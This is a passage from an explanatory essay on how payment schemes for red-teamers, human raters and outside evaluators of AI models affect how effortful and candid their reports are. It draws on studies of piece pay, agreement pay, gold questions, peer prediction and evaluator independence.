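|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60 | Exaggerating | Exaggerating |
| 10% | $44 | Exaggerating | Exaggerating |
| 25% | $20 | Searching honestly | Exaggerating |
| 40% | −$4 | Searching honestly | Reporting no failure |
| 50% | −$20 | Searching honestly | Reporting no failure |

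At the start, an honest search pays better than exaggerating once the chance of a check exceeds 22.5 per cent. After two fruitless hours, an honest report earns her nothing, so the chance must exceed 37.5 per cent for honesty to pay better. Both thresholds would be lower if the figures included any value she places on telling the truth. The figures also assume that a check always exposes an exaggeration, although two reviewers may well disagree about whether a borderline answer is serious.

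The temptation grows as models get safer. If her chance of finding a real failure falls from 40 to 10 per cent, an honest search is worth only $6 to her, and the company must check about 34 per cent of findings to make honest searching the better choice at the start.

The company could instead pay her $20 for the two hours and add $10 for a confirmed failure. With a 40 per cent success rate, this also costs $24 on average. Exaggerating after a fruitless search now gains her at most $10, so a 10 per cent chance of a check is enough to deter her. But she also has less reason to search hard. Raising her chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent now earns her only $1 more on average, compared with $6 under the old scheme.

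Paying a red-teamer for her time also gives her a reason to write up a search that found nothing. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many testers tried to break it and which methods they used. A red-teamer who is paid only for finding failures may keep returning to tricks that have worked before, since a new line of attack could use up her two hours and earn her nothing.

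Payment for success works better when the company can easily reproduce a finding. For example, to win OpenAI's bounty for defeating its biological safeguards, a tester must submit a working prompt, which OpenAI can run itself. A tester would gain very little by exaggerating, though people who can't afford to work unpaid might not enter.

### When Google's raters may skip a task

Raters can admit that they lack the knowledge to judge an answer by skipping the task. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had restricted this option for GlobalLogic's contractors who evaluate Gemini. Under the old guidelines, raters without "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" were supposed to skip a prompt, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. The new guidelines read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."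 Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified. Google's spokesperson Shira McNamara replied that raters also give valuable feedback on style and format, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). She said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help Google measure how well its systems work. Google also told Engadget the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood. It pointed to FACTS Grounding, a new benchmark that tests whether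 a model's answers are accurate. In a 2025 statement to The Guardian, quoted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), Google again said that ratings don't directly affect its "algorithms or models".

Google's reply is reasonable about presentation, since someone who knows no chemistry can still see that a table is garbled or that an answer ignores half the question. Accuracy is harder for that person to judge. Even if the ratings are only used to measure Gemini and never to train it, inaccurate ratings can make a faulty version look good.

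The new rule's effect depends largely on how Google uses the notes, which it didn't explain in these statements. If its engineers discard accuracy scores from raters who admit they don't know the subject, the rule may do little harm and yield more feedback on style. If they average those scores with the rest, confident but wrong answers will probably be rated too highly. Raters could look up the subject, but a short time allowance discourages this. In the AWU-CWA survey, which covered many vendors besides GlobalLogic, 46 per cent of respondents said that, several times a week or more, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

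### Whether higher pay improves the work

Mason and Watts (2009) found that people on Mechanical Turk did more work when they were paid more, but the work was no more accurate. In one task, participants put shuffled traffic-camera images back in order (Watts, *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, The Penn Gazette). The study was done long before companies hired people there to rate chatbots. Mason and Watts suggested that higher pay had changed people's idea of what their work was worth, so they felt no more motivated than those who earned less.

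Later experiments found that pay can improve quality on some tasks. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread articles into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling mistakes. The base payment was 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found, and some received the extra dollar regardless. Both groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. The researchers paid 97 cents per worker in total with the conditional bonus, compared with $1.50 with the guaranteed one.

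A 5-cent bonus had little effect, but people found 1.4 more mistakes for each additional dollar of bonus. A bonus for finding every mistake that others found didn't clearly help, perhaps because some people gave up on earning it.

In a second task, workers looked for differences between pairs of images. Raising the flat payment from 50 cents to $1.50 again improved accuracy, and a 50-cent payment with a $1 bonus for good work improved it further. But bonuses made no clear difference when people transcribed handwriting or recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Workers already got 95 per cent of the handwritten words right without a bonus, which left little room for improvement. They got only 75 per cent of the spoken words right, but spending longer on the recordings didn't seem to help.

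Ho and colleagues concluded that bonuses work on "effort-responsive" tasks, where more effort produces better answers. On the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with finding 0.42 more mistakes. To identify such tasks, they recommend that employers run a small trial with fixed pay and check whether people who take longer do better. By this reasoning, a bonus might help a rater check the dates in an answer about a treaty, but probably wouldn't help her decide which of two poems is more moving.

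The proofreading experiment also showed how much workers care about rejection. Some workers were told in advance that finding one mistake would guarantee the base payment. When no bonus was offered, they found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without that guarantee. Ho and colleagues infer that Mechanical Turk workers normally guess how good their work must be to earn anything, and that higher pay makes them try harder to reach that level. They suggest that Mason and Watts saw no such effect because the instructions in that study may already have made clear what was required. Fear of rejection may be useful when a worker is looking for spelling mistakes, but it may push a rater who has to give an opinion towards the answer she thinks the vendor wants.

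Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* that the size of a bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus in that research was four times the base payment and may already have been enough to get workers' best effort. Yin and colleagues also found that when workers did two similar tasks in a row, they tried harder if the bonus rose and less hard if it fell. A vendor that cuts raters' pay halfway through a project may therefore get worse labels than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

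These experiments measured accuracy on tasks with known answers, and participants had no reason to hide a spelling mistake. The results therefore show that pay can increase effort, but not that it can make people more candid. Researchers have since begun to study payments for AI feedback. For example, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes an experiment on Prolific in which people compared AI answers and earned a bonus for getting the gold questions right.

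Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse the problem mathematically. In their model, a rater who doesn't take care over a comparison picks an answer at random. If 80 per cent of people prefer answer A, and raters treat only half of their comparisons carefully, the expected share of labels for A is:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

If careless raters choose at random, the preference for A looks weaker but doesn't reverse. Real raters in a hurry may instead tend to pick the longer answer because it looks more thorough, in which case their mistakes will favour long answers.

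Liu and colleagues also compare an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with the measured quality of a rater's work. With either, the company does worse than if it could observe quality perfectly. Inspecting four times as many labels cuts that loss to about a quarter with steadily rising pay, but only to a little under half with the all-or-nothing bonus. These results come from the mathematics of large samples, not an experiment on paid raters. They also depend on a good measure of quality, which is hard to find when people legitimately prefer different answers.

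Fixed pay per task also rewards people for giving the work to a chatbot. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 Americans to complete surveys about privacy and drones. Based on signs such as pasted text, they estimated that chatbot use ranged from under 10 per cent of participants on Prolific to over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. The basic five-minute survey paid $1.25 on both sites, so piece pay alone can't explain the difference. On Prolific, doubling both the length of the survey and the fee had little effect. They didn't test hourly pay, and they couldn't confirm which answers came from chatbots.

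### Whether hourly pay invites idling

Employers have good reason to worry that people on hourly pay will work slowly. The economist Edward Lazear studied the switch from hourly to piece pay at Safelite, an American company that installs car windscreens. Productivity rose by 44 per cent and workers earned more, according to Mao, Kamar and colleagues in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*. But Safelite also had a policy that discouraged low-quality work. Such work is harder to detect in labelling, because a hasty label looks much like a careful one, whereas a customer is likely to notice a leaking windscreen.

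Mao and colleagues tested the question on a task closer to rating, asking 356 Mechanical Turk workers to examine graphs of stars' brightness and mark the dips that occur when a planet passes in front of a star. The researchers had added simulated planets to some graphs, so they knew where the true dips were. They randomly assigned workers to earn about 3.3 cents per graph, 2 cents per mark or 8 cents per minute. The rates were meant to produce similar hourly earnings, and workers earned between $4.80 and $5.58 an hour.

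| Payment | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were correct | Share of true dips found | Time inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | 21 | 1.38 | 66% | 45% | 10% |
| Per mark | 28 | 1.90 | 64% | 49% | 10% |
| Per minute | 35 | 1.35 | 71% | 50% | 15% |

People on time pay idled more, but only by about 5 percentage points. Even excluding inactive time, they spent roughly 29 seconds on each graph, compared with 19 for people paid per graph. Their marks were also the most accurate. Each graph cost about 4.6 cents under time pay and 3.3 cents under piece pay, so a company that needs many rough labels might sensibly choose piece pay.

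The people paid for each mark resemble red-teamers paid for each failure they find. They marked the most dips, and a larger share of their marks were wrong. Some may have marked doubtful dips just for the money, but Mao and colleagues also suggest that they might "see" more dips without meaning to be dishonest. A red-teamer on success pay could come to believe that a borderline answer is dangerous. Checking her finding would catch the mistake, but the threat of a penalty wouldn't deter her, because she thinks she is telling the truth.

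The experiment limited idling by ending a session after three minutes of inactivity and capping each person's work at an hour. The other pay schemes needed limits too, because people could have clicked through the graphs or filled them with false dips. The researchers therefore made everyone spend at least five seconds on each graph and allowed no more than eight marks. Many workers said they stopped early because they doubted the quality of their work, partly out of concern for the researchers and partly for fear of rejection.

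An employer can detect idling more easily than haste, because slow work appears on the bill as extra hours. But hourly pay doesn't remove the pressure to rush if the vendor drops the slowest people. In the AWU-CWA survey, 81 per cent of workers were employees rather than independent contractors, and many still had to meet estimated times. A vendor could instead use those times to find problems. If one rater takes ten minutes over a five-minute task, she may be idling or unusually careful, and someone should look at her work. If most raters take ten minutes, the estimate is probably too low.

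## Payment for giving the expected answer

A bad label has no visible defect, so a vendor usually checks a rater's work by comparing her labels with those of other raters or with official answers it already has. When her pay or her access to further work depends on the match, she is on agreement pay. Unlike piece pay, agreement pay gives her a reason to report the answer she expects to match, even if she believes a different one.

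### Matching other raters

A chatbot tells a user how to clean a bathroom with two products. One rater notices that the last step is to mix them, which she believes would release a poisonous gas. She thinks the answer is unsafe, but she expects only 30 per cent of the other raters to say so, because most will skim the end. The vendor pays her a $1 bonus if her label matches that of another rater picked at random.

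| Her label | Chance of a match | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe", which she believes | 30% | 30 cents |
| "Safe" | 70% | 70 cents |

Honesty costs her 40 cents, so by the rule for truthful reporting she will write "unsafe" only if telling the truth is worth at least that much to her. Her expected bonus depends only on what she thinks the other rater will write, however sure she is about the gas. The pressure to write "safe" is stronger if the vendor instead pays her for matching the majority of nine other raters. If each of them has a 30 per cent chance of writing "unsafe", a majority will write it only about 10 per cent of the time, so she can expect 10 cents for answering honestly and 90 cents for writing "safe".

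A rater can expect to earn more by answering honestly whenever she thinks more than half of her peers share her view, as is the case on most easy tasks. On hard tasks, the raters with a reason to lie are those who think they have noticed something others will miss. The company would want to hear from all of them, even though some will be wrong.

The resulting errors favor the expected answer, because nobody has a reason to lie in the other direction. If 30 of 100 raters think the answer is unsafe, and half of those 30 value telling the truth at less than 40 cents, only 15 will write "unsafe". Two raters picked at random would then agree about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if everyone were honest. A vendor that judges quality by agreement would conclude that its raters had improved. If it also tells raters how often they matched, the remaining 15 may expect even fewer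 others to agree with them on the next task.

Paying for agreement is much safer when careful people nearly always reach the same answer. Ho and colleagues paid proofreaders a bonus for finding mistakes that other workers had found, and the bonus made them more thorough. A proofreader who spots a misspelt word has good reason to expect that other careful people will spot it too.

### Gold questions

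Gold questions check a rater's answers against an official answer instead of her peers' answers. The vendor mixes them in with ordinary tasks without marking them. A careful rater can pass by saying what she thinks if the official answer is obviously right, but if it is debatable, she has to guess the company's view.

The gold questions can affect all her answers because she can't tell them from the other tasks. Suppose one task in ten is a gold question, and getting one wrong costs her $5 in future work. She thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the official label for the cleaning advice is "safe". If the task is a gold question, her expected loss is $3.50 if she writes "unsafe" and $1.50 if she writes "safe". Since only one task in ten is a gold question, answering honestly costs her 20 cents on average. She faces that cost on every disputed task that could be a gold question.

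*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* argues that good gold questions should have almost certain answers and look like ordinary tasks. If raters would split evenly between two answers, a vendor can't tell a thoughtful rater from one who guessed at random. One of the paper's examples of a bad gold question asks for the history of the bed and has two long, similar replies. If gold questions look different from ordinary tasks, raters can save their effort for them. But the better gold questions are disguised, the more ordinary tasks a worried rater will treat as possible tests, so it is important to keep debatable questions out of the gold set.

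The researchers tested two kinds of gold question on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person read nine pairs of chatbot responses to questionable requests, such as how to smuggle weapons across a border, and chose the safer response in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions. Everyone received a base payment, plus a bonus of half that amount if they answered both gold questions correctly. The instructions told them that the bonus depended on an attention check that looked similar to the other questions.

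For 45 people, the two gold questions were ordinary comparisons with very clear answers. The other 45 saw the same comparisons with an added sentence telling them which response to select to get the bonus. The researchers compared how well the two groups did on the other seven questions, whose answers were also fairly clear.

| Kind of gold question | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
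|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Comparison with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary comparisons separated good raters from poor ones better, though the larger gap was less than one question in seven. The researchers suggest that these gold questions may also have encouraged people to be careful. The experiment can't confirm this because everyone could earn the bonus, which left no comparison group.

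For the questions with an instruction, the researchers chose the "correct" response at random. In one question, about making a former partner feel bad on social media, the "correct" response recommended public humiliation. The task was to choose the safer response, so a person who did that but overlooked the instruction lost the bonus, and a person who followed the instruction was paid for a label she probably didn't believe. Some of the people who failed may therefore have been paying attention to the responses, which could partly explain the smaller gap.

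To find questions with clear answers, the researchers picked the comparisons on which a reward model had the highest confidence. This is cheap, and on most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the existing label in more than 90 per cent of these comparisons. But a reward model is trained on the judgments of earlier raters. If nearly all of those raters overlooked the same danger, the model could give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the vendor would then penalise a new rater who noticed the danger. The researchers suggest having human experts check the selected comparisons, which would help if the experts don't overlook the same things as the earlier raters.

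Adding more gold questions has limits too. According to the paper's mathematical analysis, a rater who is almost sure to pass the test will ease off until she is close to the pass mark, because the extra effort no longer earns her anything. The company therefore has to raise the pass mark as it adds questions. The analysis models only how much effort a rater makes, so it doesn't cover whether a rater who works hard and reaches an unpopular conclusion will report it.

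### Hiring people who already agree

Companies can test whether candidates agree with them before hiring anyone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how OpenAI's researchers recruited labelers for InstructGPT. The researchers first labelled a set of prompts and answers themselves, then measured candidates' agreement with them on flagging sensitive content and ranking answers by quality. They aimed for at least 75 per cent agreement on each task, though they treated the cutoffs as soft. They also scored candidates' written replies to delicate prompts out of seven, looking for an average of about six.

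The researchers screened candidates this way because their prompts came from a wide range of users, and they wanted people who would notice and respond well to toxic, sexual, violent or political material. They also wanted a team that could recognise offensive material about many groups, but they couldn't legally hire by demographic characteristics, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging. Screening like this may well make a team more alert to harm.

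Meta set a higher standard for candidates to work on its Llama 2 models. One test described in *Llama 2* (2023) had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates passed if they agreed with the preferences of Meta's team on at least 27 of them (87 per cent). Another test, which included questions on sensitive topics, required 80 per cent agreement with the team's criteria.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lists agreement with other annotators and with experts as the two standard criteria for screening annotators. Projects can choose how strictly to apply them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses whether a company should remove an annotator who gives too many unexpected responses. It finds that existing projects handle such questions in very different ways and often explain their reasons only partly or not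 at all.

A demanding test can screen out nearly everyone who holds a particular view, even if all the candidates answer honestly. Suppose a 31-question test uses Meta's pass mark, and 21 questions are clear while 10 depend on how cautious a chatbot should be. Most candidates share the researchers' attitude to caution and match their answers 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of question. A more cautious minority is just as careful, and matches 90 per cent of the time on the clear questions but only 40 per cent on the others. About 81 per cent of the first group would pass, compared with about 4 per cent of the second. If the cautious group made up 30 per cent of candidates, it would make up only about 2 per cent of those who passed.

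These figures are invented, and a real test may contain few questions of this kind. A company that has decided how cautious its chatbot should be may also be entitled to select raters this way, since it needs people who can apply its policy, and those who would constantly prefer a different one are a poor fit. But the resulting team's labels are not evidence that the policy is right. Because the test screened out people who disagreed, nearly everyone on the team will sincerely think the policy is right, and would say so in a confidential survey.

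### Dropping people who disagree

Most companies also need a way to remove bad raters after hiring them. Filters based on agreement can do this well, as Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) found in *Brexit Means Brexit* when they hired Mechanical Turk workers to label posts from a Reddit forum. The workers weren't judging AI outputs, but the researchers had to remove bad raters, as a vendor does. Eight workers labeled each post as pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit or neither, and the researchers used the most common label.

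In small trials, up to 80 per cent of labels matched the winning one. In the first two full batches, the figure fell to 75 and 71 per cent. The researchers investigated and found that a few very active workers were labelling posts without reading them, either at random or by a fixed rule. All the workers had met the site's usual standards of at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98 per cent.

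The researchers then calculated how often each worker agreed with the majority of the others, and flagged anyone who agreed less than 25 per cent of the time. After they had the posts labelled by those workers relabelled, agreement in the two batches rose to 87 and 91 per cent. For later batches, they admitted only workers who had labelled at least 20 posts and agreed with the majority at least half the time.

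Replacing the people who disagreed most was bound to raise agreement, so the increase doesn't prove that the labels became more accurate. The inspection is better evidence, because it identified people who weren't reading the posts, and removing them was surely an improvement.

The 25 per cent rule is also easy to get past. A worker who picks one of the three labels at random will match the majority about a third of the time, so the rule would usually miss her. In the finished dataset, 78 per cent of the posts are labelled "neither", so a worker who marked every post "neither" without reading it would easily have agreed often enough to join the approved list. One who marked every post "pro-Brexit" would have agreed less than 5 per cent of the time. The filter is therefore best at catching careless workers who favour a rare label, but it could also have removed careful workers who often chose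 one.

Finally, Rizoiu and colleagues discarded every post on which fewer than five of the eight workers agreed, because they considered such posts ambiguous. This probably affected the rarest label most.

| Label | Share of the final dataset | Agreement before discarding posts | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Brexit | 4.5% | 62% | 72% |
| Anti-Brexit | 17.7% | 69% | 74% |
| Neither | 77.9% | 76% | 82% |

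Before this step, an average of just under five out of eight workers agreed on the pro-Brexit label for posts that received it, so many of these posts must have been close to the cutoff. The researchers think workers found them harder to label because they saw fewer examples. That could explain the errors even if no worker hid an opinion. But "unsafe" is also likely to be a rare label when most of a chatbot's answers are harmless, so a company that discards disputed answers could lose many of the cases it most needs to examine. It could send disputed answers to a specialist instead.

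The filter can also discourage honest answers if workers know about it. Otherwise, it only selects among workers. Once a worker learns that people who often disagree stop getting work, the filter becomes a form of agreement pay, and the rater who is worried about the cleaning products has a new reason to write "safe". A vendor can reduce that pressure by using low agreement to decide whose work to check, and dropping only workers who turn out not to have read the material.

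### Paying for answers that are more common than expected

Economists and computer scientists have tried to design payments that reward honesty even when nobody knows the right answer. These payments still depend on how a rater's answers compare with her peers' answers, but not simply on whether they match.

The original method, called peer prediction, treats each label as a clue about what other people will say. Suppose that raters normally mark 20 per cent of answers like the cleaning advice as unsafe. A rater who finds this answer unsafe has some evidence that others will too, so she raises her estimate to 30 per cent. One who finds it safe lowers hers to 17.5 per cent. The vendor knows these figures. When a rater submits her label, the vendor turns it into the matching forecast, then pays her according to how well that forecast fits the label of a randomly chosen peer:

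pay = $1 × (1 − (forecast − outcome)²)

The outcome is 1 if the peer writes "unsafe" and 0 if the peer writes "safe". For our rater, who believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the peer will write "unsafe", the payments work out as follows:

| Her label | Vendor's forecast | Pay if the peer writes "unsafe" | Pay if the peer writes "safe" | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 30% | 51 cents | 91 cents | 79.0 cents |
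| "Safe" | 17.5% | 32 cents | 97 cents | 77.4 cents |

The rater now earns slightly more by answering honestly, even though she still expects most people to disagree with her. This is because she believes the 30 per cent forecast, and the formula gives the highest expected pay to the most accurate forecast. The advantage is only 1.6 cents, though the vendor could increase it by multiplying all the payments. A bigger obstacle is that the vendor must know in advance how finding an answer safe or unsafe changes raters' beliefs.

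The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec removed that requirement in 2004 with a method he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater gives her own label and also predicts what share of the others will choose each label. Her score has two parts:

score = ln(actual share choosing her label ÷ average predicted share) + α × (accuracy of her own prediction)

The average in the first part is a geometric mean, found by multiplying the n predictions together and taking the nth root. The accuracy term is the sum, over all the labels, of actual share × ln(her predicted share ÷ actual share). It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The vendor sets how much accuracy counts by choosing α, a positive number.

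The first part rewards labels that are more common than people predicted. If 30 per cent of raters write "unsafe" and the average prediction was 20 per cent, each of them scores ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41. Those who wrote "safe" score ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80), or about −0.13. If the vendor pays 50 cents plus 50 cents per point, then ignoring the accuracy term, a rater earns about 70 cents for "unsafe" and 43 cents for "safe". Under the simple matching bonus, a rater earned 30 cents for "unsafe" and 70 cents for "safe".

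Honesty pays because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Our rater thinks that 30 per cent will write "unsafe", but she knows that people who found the answer safe will predict a lower figure. She therefore expects "unsafe" to be more common than the average prediction. A rater who finds the answer safe can reason in the same way about "safe".

The proof depends on several assumptions:

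- Raters start with the same general beliefs, and revise them in the way that probability theory prescribes.
- There are enough raters that no single person changes the averages much. Later versions work with small groups when there are only two possible labels.
- Raters work independently, try to maximise their expected score and expect other people to be honest.

The assumption about shared beliefs is a serious problem for expert raters. Suppose our rater is a chemist who knows from experience that almost nobody without her training will notice the gas. She expects only 5 per cent of raters to write "unsafe" but thinks the average prediction will be 20 per cent. She would expect "unsafe" to score ln(0.05 ÷ 0.20), or −1.39, and "safe" to score 0.17. The method would penalise her for reporting a danger because she knows how few people will recognise it. A company would do better to ask chemists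 to judge the chemistry and pay them a flat fee.

Collusion is a risk with both methods. Under peer prediction, if all the raters agree to write "safe" without reading anything, each earns 97 cents, which is more than an honest rater can expect. The Bayesian truth serum is harder for everyone to exploit together, because if α is 1 the scores add up to zero and the raters can't all gain. But a smaller group can still gain while the others lose. Suppose 20 of 100 raters would honestly write "unsafe", and everyone predicts exactly that. If 30 others agree in a private chat to write "unsafe" too, its share rises to 50 per cent, and everyone who wrote it scores 0.92 on the first part instead of zero. Dias found that raters already meet in online groups to help each other with instructions, so a group like this wouldn't be hard to organise.

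A simpler related scheme, the peer truth serum, keeps the matching bonus but makes it larger for labels that are usually rare. With the usual shares of 20 and 80 per cent, a vendor might pay $2 for a match on "unsafe" and 50 cents for a match on "safe". Our original rater then expects 60 cents for honestly writing "unsafe" (30 per cent of $2) and 35 cents for writing "safe" (70 per cent of 50 cents). *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, published in 2014, reports experiments in which this scheme corrected shared biases that adding more workers could not have removed. It raised accuracy by up to 80 per cent, though the typical gain was smaller. This is some evidence that such payments can reduce directional errors as well as random ones.

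### What happened when researchers compared the schemes

Few raters will work through a payment formula before they label a chatbot's answer, so it matters how these schemes perform with real people. In an early comparison, *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) assigned workers in an online labour market to a range of social and financial incentives and asked them questions about the content of a website. The workers did better than chance overall, but how much better depended heavily on how hard the question was.

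Most of the incentives had little effect on accuracy. The two that improved it combined money with a reason to think about how other people would answer. In one, based on the Bayesian truth serum, workers predicted others' responses and were told that they would have a better chance of a bonus if their own answers proved more common than people had predicted. In the other, workers were warned that they would be penalised for disagreeing with their peers.

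In the second result, a plain penalty for disagreement made the answers more accurate, so agreement pay does not always damage feedback. The most likely explanation is that, as in the proofreading case, most people could find the answers if they looked carefully. Workers who expected others to be careful therefore had a reason to be careful too. The result doesn't show how a penalty would affect someone who had looked carefully and seen something the others hadn't.

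It also isn't clear that the truth serum worked for the reason Prelec gave. Workers may have understood the mathematics, or they may have believed the researchers who said that honest answers would earn them more. Or being asked for a prediction may have slowed them down and made them reread the page. If that last explanation is right, a vendor could get much of the benefit by asking raters for a prediction and paying everyone the same.

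### Whether raters guess what the client wants

Even without a bonus for matching, a rater may try to work out what the client hopes to hear. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) describe this in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. In 2019 they spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and did 24 interviews with annotators, managers and engineers.

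The clearest case was at the Buenos Aires company, which was competing for a contract with a large local corporation. The corporation wanted the vehicles entering a petrol station in a video counted by type, but it left the annotators to choose the types. They had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. Several of them worried that they didn't know what the client expected. Nati, who checked the quality of their work, said, "We try to guess what the client would value the most."

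The workers earned a steady wage of $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, so nobody on the team would have earned more for a particular count. Their employer, however, stood to win or lose a client, and it passed that pressure on through its managers and quality checks. When Miceli and colleagues asked people at both companies and at three larger ones what quality meant, their answers amounted to doing what the client expected.

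It is less clear that these workers were hiding their opinions. The best way to sort vehicles depends on what is useful to the client, so guessing the client's wishes was a sensible way to do the job. Most annotators also told the researchers that the labels were self-evident. At the Sofia company, annotators sorted photographs of faces by sex, age group and a short list of ethnicities. One annotator, Ali, insisted that this was easy, and zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes to show how he could tell whether she was over 65. The researchers found the categories arbitrary, but Ali apparently believed what he reported.

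Elisabeth, who reviewed other annotators' work in Buenos Aires, said that on an earlier project she had been certain she understood the instructions correctly until the client rejected her interpretation. She then concluded that she had been wrong all along. Perhaps she had, since the client wrote the instructions. But if clients' corrections regularly change what reviewers believe, reviewers' later labels will be candid but still reflect the client's opinion, and anonymity wouldn't restore the opinions they started with.

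The interviews have some limits as evidence about today's raters. The annotators worked on images several years before companies began hiring large numbers of people to judge chatbots. Many annotators in Sofia spoke little English, the language of the interviews, and gave short answers. Both companies recruited from poor or vulnerable groups, and the researchers chose these companies partly because they expected power differences to be more visible there.

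*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation, published between 2020 and 2025 at seven academic conferences. It concludes that the threat of not being paid leads workers in poorer countries to suppress their own cultural knowledge and guess what the requester wants. These workers would be knowingly reporting something they didn't believe, which would be a clear failure of candor. But the review cites only three studies for this point and gives no estimate alongside them of how many workers behave this way.

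The review makes a stronger case against how companies combine labels. Majority voting hides the views of smaller groups, and a project can raise its agreement score by removing the people or posts that lower it, as the Brexit study did. The review cites an experiment in which changing who sat on a simulated jury changed 14 per cent of the decisions about whether a comment was toxic. Munir, Mah and colleagues want researchers to treat disagreement as information about the world. Some of it is, but some comes from people who aren't reading, and a company has to find out which kind it has before deciding what to keep.

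Survey experiments give a reason to doubt that people change their answers much to please whoever is asking. In five experiments with more than 12,000 people, published in 2019, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told some participants what the researchers expected to find. This made almost no difference to the results. Even offering extra money for the expected answers didn't consistently change how people responded.

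The economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth took a similar approach in 2018, using 11 standard tasks that measured things such as generosity, trust and willingness to take risks. They told one group that the researchers expected high responses and another that the researchers expected low ones. The groups differed by only 0.13 standard deviations on average, so a typical person in the higher group would have ranked at about the 55th percentile of the lower one. When the researchers asked people outright to do them a favour by giving a higher or lower response than usual, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, which would put that person at about the 73rd percentile.

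Most survey participants deal with a researcher once and get paid whatever they say. Raters depend on the same vendor for their next task, and an unwelcome answer can lose them pay or work. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. On some platforms, requesters can keep and use the work they reject. Requesters can also block workers who send them feedback, and Mechanical Turk has reportedly suspended people for criticising Amazon.

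A survey also asks for something only the participant can know, such as how much she would give to a stranger, whereas a rater is often told to apply the company's standards, so what the client wants is part of the right answer. Díaz and colleagues point out that workers tend to see requesters as better informed, because the requesters supplied both the data and the labels. And a rater who fails a gold question, or whose reviewer sends her work back, gets something much closer to a direct request than to a hint. The larger effect that de Quidt and colleagues found may therefore be the better guide, although their participants had nothing to lose by refusing.

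The survey experiments are evidence against the idea that raters distort their answers merely out of politeness. If raters often write what the client wants to hear, the reason is probably that their income depends on it or that they have come to accept the client's view. A company could learn more by asking raters, for a sample of tasks, which label the guidelines require and which label they would choose themselves, with a flat payment for both answers. The rater who was worried about the cleaning products could then answer "safe" to the first question and "unsafe" to the second without losing pay.

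## Evaluators who depend on the company they evaluate

Like raters, the outside evaluators that AI companies invite to test their models can lose work by giving an unwelcome answer. A single label from a rater hardly matters to the company, but an evaluator's report can embarrass it or give it a reason to delay a release.

### Four questions about independence

An evaluator that is a separate organisation can still need the company's money or permission, yet companies often call it independent because it is separate. More useful tests of independence are who chooses the evaluator, who pays it, who controls its access to the model, and who can block publication.

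| Evaluator | Who chooses it | Who pays | Who controls access | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house safety team | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| Paid red-teaming contractor | The company | The company | The company | Usually the company, through an NDA |
| Non-profit with free access | The non-profit and the company, by agreement | Donors, though the company provides free use of its models | The company, until it releases the model | Whoever the agreement names |
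| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The company, unless a law compels it to give access | The government, and the company if their agreement allows it |

An in-house team depends on the company in all four ways, though it usually knows the model best. A contractor has other clients but may badly want to keep this one. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This policy rules out paying only for a reassuring report, but it doesn't guarantee the next contract. If a contractor earns $200,000 per project and thinks a harsh report would cut its chance of another project from 80 to 50 per cent, a harsh but honest report would cost it $60,000 in expected income, even though its current fee is fixed.

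The best-known non-profit evaluator is METR, which studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. It relies on donations, takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new funding commitments for the six months to August 2026, so METR could probably keep operating after a dispute with any one company.

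The access would be much harder to replace. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which involved a partnership with the developer. The three without company involvement were all on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models.

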